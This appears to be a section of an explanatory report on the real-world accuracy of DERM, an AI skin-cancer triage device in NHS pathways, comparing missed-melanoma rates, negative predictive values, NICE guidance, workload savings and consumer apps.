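
*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) reports on 14,500 cases at two hospitals. According to NICE, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. But the study found no skin cancer among 1,783 patients whom the later of two DERM versions had marked for discharge, and the researchers concluded that hospitals could safely drop the second read for low-risk lesions. If every patient's outcome were known, zero cancers in 1,783 would put the true cancer rate among such patients below about 1.7 in 1,000,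 with 95% confidence.

*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Anderson, Lo and Guitera, 2024), a commentary on the study, questioned that conclusion. In their *Response*, the original researchers accept that the commentary was partly right about attrition bias, the distortion that arises when some patients' outcomes are missing, but say the bias does not substantially undermine the results.

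A larger dataset did contain missed melanomas. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), a white paper by the firm Edge Health, covers 33,693 lesions from ten hospital pathways.

| DERM's label | Confirmed melanomas |
|---|---|
| Melanoma | 776 |
| Another label that leads to review | 19 |
| No label that leads to review | 40 |
| Total | 835 |

Without a second read, DERM would have discharged the patients with those 40 melanomas, 4.8% of the total. Twenty-five of the 40 were non-invasive (melanoma in situ or lentigo maligna). Ten were superficial spreading melanomas and one was a nodular melanoma, a type that usually grows fast.

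The most recent company data come from *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues at Skin Analytics. It covers lesions from December 2023 to November 2025, all with a second read, so it leaves out any patients whom DERM discharged on its own. DERM detected 96.9% of 1,889 melanomas and missed about 59. Its detection rates for squamous and basal cell carcinomas imply that it missed about 160 of them.

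Earnshaw and colleagues, who work for the NHS and not for the company, studied the first three months of DERM's use at a hospital in Salford. DERM marked 311 lesions for discharge. Second readers agreed on 231 and sent the other 80 for an appointment, which led to 35 biopsies and the diagnosis of four cancers, none of them melanoma.

| Study | DERM's benign calls | Melanomas among them | Other skin cancers among them |
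|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues (later version) | 1,783 patients | 0 | 0 |
| NHS England white paper | Not reported | 40 | Not reported |
| McLauchlan and colleagues | About 43,000 | About 59 | About 160 |
| Earnshaw and colleagues | 311 | 0 | 4 |

In the company's data, about 1.4 in 1,000 benign calls were melanomas, close to the rate in the hypothetical cohort from earlier sections. At Salford, four of 311 benign calls were cancers, a rate of 1.3%, compared with 0.5% in the company's data. But with so few cases, the true rate at Salford could be from about 0.4% to 3.3%.

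Whether a cancer is missed also depends on what the hospital does with lesions that DERM labels as less serious. At Salford, three lesions that DERM labelled actinic keratosis were cancers, including an invasive melanoma. The patients had appointments anyway, but Skin Analytics says hospitals "often but not always" send actinic keratoses to a dermatologist. Earnshaw and colleagues warn that if a hospital gives these lesions low priority, it could considerably delay the diagnosis of a cancer like these.

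### 99.8% against 98.9%

The best-known comparison of DERM with dermatologists comes from the white paper, and it is weaker than it looks. DERM's negative predictive value for melanoma, the share of lesions judged not to be melanoma that were in fact not melanoma, was 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person.

The dermatologists' figure comes from only two studies, with a total of 1,714 lesions and about 46 melanomas. Because melanomas made up just 2.7% of the lesions, a negative predictive value of 98.9% implies that the dermatologists missed at least about a third of the melanomas, assuming a specificity of at least 80%. In Cochrane's pooled results, clinicians using dermoscopy in person missed only 8%.

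DERM's negative predictive value also covers every lesion it did not label as melanoma, including those it labelled as another cancer and sent for review, so it isn't the share of discharged patients who were free of melanoma. If half of those 26,944 lesions were labelled benign, and all 40 missed melanomas were among them, the negative predictive value for discharged patients would be 99.7%.

The third reason is prevalence. If π is the share of lesions that are melanomas, then:

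negative predictive value = specificity × (1 − π) / [specificity × (1 − π) + (1 − sensitivity) × π]

In the white paper, DERM had a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 81.8% for the melanoma label. The table shows the results these rates would produce in groups with different shares of melanomas, alongside the dermatologists' results at a similar prevalence.

| Share of melanomas | DERM (calculated) | Dermatologists (pooled studies) | Calling every lesion benign |
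|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| 8.1% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 91.9% |
| 19.5% | 97.9% | 97.6% (photographs only) | 80.5% |

At the lowest prevalence, labeling every lesion benign scores only 2.3 percentage points less than DERM. At the highest prevalence, DERM scores only slightly higher than dermatologists. These figures depend on DERM keeping the same specificity in a clinic with more melanomas, where the benign lesions may also look more suspicious.

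The company's 99.5% figure covers all skin cancers and comes from the data that McLauchlan and colleagues describe, in which 10.7% of lesions with a known outcome were cancers. Earnshaw and colleagues found a negative predictive value of only 85%, mainly because they calculated it on biopsied lesions, about 42% of which were cancers. The two figures don't contradict each other because they describe different groups of patients.

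### Benign calls that nobody biopsies

The company's other headline figure, that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers, can only include diagnosed cancers. McLauchlan and colleagues had a known outcome for 77.5% of the lesions that DERM assessed. For benign lesions without a biopsy, they accepted the dermatologist's diagnosis. If DERM and the second reader both mistook a melanoma for a mole, the researchers would count it as correctly identified as benign.

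A second reader who sees the same photograph may well make the same mistake, since lesions that are hard for networks are often hard for dermatologists too. If second readers catch only half of the melanomas that DERM labels benign, the 59 known misses would imply about 118 in total, and DERM's sensitivity for melanoma would be 93.9%, not 96.9%. If they catch two thirds, it would be 95.4%.

Including lesions that were never biopsied also raises measured specificity. DERM classified as benign 87.1% of the lesions that a dermatologist had diagnosed as benign by appearance, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy had shown to be benign. On the ISIC 2020 test set, AUC was also much higher for unbiopsied lesions than for biopsied ones.

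Following patients for longer would reveal some of the missed cancers. The NHS England white paper found 24 lesions for which patients came back, on average 16 months after a dermatologist had discharged them. These included one melanoma, four squamous cell carcinomas and six basal cell carcinomas, though some of the lesions may have changed in the meantime. The study covered only 21 months, so many patients whose cancers both DERM and the dermatologist had missed would not yet have returned.

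### Direct comparisons with dermatologists

Two studies that NICE reviewed tested DERM and dermatologists on the same patients. One, DERM-005, is reported in *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device*. The table also includes results from Salford. All the figures are for skin cancer of any type.

| Study | Dermatologists' method | Sensitivity: DERM | Sensitivity: dermatologists | Specificity: DERM | Specificity: dermatologists |
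|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | In person | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |
| DERM-005 | Photographs | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Salford, biopsied lesions | In person | 95.3% | 88.5% | 21% | 61% |

DERM found about as many cancers as dermatologists did but raised more false alarms than dermatologists who saw the patient. NICE points out that neither of the first two studies tested whether the methods were equivalent. The DERM-005 percentages fit 63 and 65 detections out of 67 cancers, so DERM and the dermatologists probably differed by two patients. The Salford comparison is unfair to dermatologists because they had been worried enough to biopsy every lesion in it, including the cancers they thought were probably something else.

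DERM was much worse at naming the condition. At Salford, its diagnosis exactly matched the pathologist's for 28.6% of biopsied lesions, compared with 61.6% for dermatologists. This is partly deliberate, because its thresholds favour the more serious label. But Earnshaw and colleagues worry that wrong labels could influence the dermatologist who sees the patient next. They suggest showing only "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign".

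Results may also change with each new version. Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports that a study of one version, DERM+, found a sensitivity of 93.7% for melanoma, slightly below the company's 95% target.

### NICE's conditions

NICE's draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (August 2024), said DERM needed more research before the NHS could use it. After a consultation, NICE changed its position in its final guidance of May 2025, which lets the NHS use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

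The guidance requires a health professional to review results for people with black or brown skin. In company data, DERM missed no cancers in this group, but NICE considered the numbers too small to rely on. Hospitals must also monitor DERM's accuracy and add other safeguards, such as a second read, where necessary. NICE can withdraw the guidance if the company does not produce the evidence.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises new sites to consider starting with a second read and to move to autonomous use once they have "local confidence" in how they are using DERM. This resembles the staged approach in the previous section, but it sets no limit on missed melanomas that a site must meet before dropping the second read. It also recommends asking patients for informed consent. NHS England's *Exploring the future* describes a further safeguard, a message some months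 after discharge that reminds patients to check the lesion and tells them how to return.

Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* stresses that NICE's measures are guidance for hospitals to consider locally. The company's system can automatically send patients with the two darkest skin types to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them. The company says this typically affects 2% to 4% of patients.

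An independent study should provide much stronger evidence. Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM* describes a comparison of at least 100,000 patients from pathways that use DERM with at least 100,000 from pathways that don't. The comparison will include autonomous use of DERM, and Skin Analytics will have no say in how the researchers interpret the results. The study is still being set up, so the rollout in the South East is going ahead without its findings. The study also won't assign patients at random, and differences between hospitals could affect the comparison.

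### How much work it saves

According to NICE, about 94% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out not to be cancer, so discharging patients earlier could save a lot of consultant time. Skin Analytics expects the South East to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first outpatient appointment. It estimates that this would free 13,500 consultant hours a year, or about 27,000 half-hour appointments. Stanciuc notes that the press release containing these estimates also gives the share as up to 40%.

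The exclusions make these targets harder to reach. Of 1,000 urgent referrals, about 250 would be ineligible for DERM. If 6% of the other 750 were cancers, 705 would be non-cancerous. At the 42% specificity assumed in the company's economic model, DERM would discharge about 296 of those 705, or 30% of all referrals. That matches NHS England's estimate of around 30%. To discharge 40%, DERM would need a specificity of about 57%.

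At Salford, 22.3% of the lesions that DERM assessed led to a discharge without an in-person appointment, and dermatologists had checked each discharge. DERM could not use the pictures of 208 of the 1,230 lesions, so these also needed a remote review. A patient with two lesions could avoid an appointment only if both were judged harmless.

Skin Analytics estimates that dropping the second read would save a trust about 900 dermatologist appointments and £60,000 for every 10,000 referrals. But NICE's external assessors estimated that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, catching three of every five cancers that DERM misses. At Salford, the second read led to 20 extra appointments and about nine biopsies for each cancer it caught.

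Some patients discharged from the urgent pathway still need care. A patient with a painful rash, for example, may join the routine queue, where 441,000 people were waiting for dermatology appointments in July 2024. For this reason, NICE was unsure whether DERM would free any capacity overall.

### Objections and replies

Clinical experts who advised NICE objected that DERM recognises only a few kinds of harmless lesion. A dermatologist could diagnose and treat many of the others at the first appointment. Dermatologists who see patients in person can also examine the rest of the skin and find unnoticed cancers, although the experts admitted that services are currently too busy to do this routinely. Some staff feared that DERM's false alarms would lead to more biopsies.

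Rubeta Matin, who chairs the AI working party of the British Association of Dermatologists, sees "huge promise" in the technology but wants to know whether it can triage patients safely. Earnshaw and colleagues say that ending human review may be premature.

Patients seem to like the speed of the service more than the idea of AI deciding alone. Evaluators interviewed 21 people at four sites and found high satisfaction, but some interviewees said a professional's review was important to them. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred face-to-face assessment. They worried about missed cancers and thought people might distrust a discharge by AI and go back to their family doctor.

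Supporters reply that waiting also harms patients. Skin Analytics' *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) reported that 11% of urgent skin cancer referrals were waiting more than four weeks for a first assessment. In NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document*, the company adds that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are in non-urgent queues. NHS England argues in the same document that reviewing photographs remotely takes up the same dermatologists' time, so only automated AI can really reduce their workload.

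These are good reasons to want automatic discharge, but they don't show that it helps. If hospitals use the time they save to see patients in the routine queue sooner, they might find more cancers than DERM misses. No study has yet measured both numbers.

### Phone apps without a clinician

Consumer apps also assess photographs of skin lesions, but without the safeguards around DERM. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reports on a Northwestern Medicine study, published in December, that tested ten apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients. None of the apps met the accuracy benchmarks for both spotting lesions that could be cancer and ruling out harmless ones. According to Angela Lamb, a dermatologist not involved in the study, one app missed all 20 biopsy-confirmed melanomas.

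DERM's patients have already seen a doctor, trained staff take the pictures, and a dermatologist reviews the lesions that DERM labels as cancer. Someone who uses an app at home may have none of this. If the app wrongly labels a melanoma as harmless, the user may never see a doctor about it.
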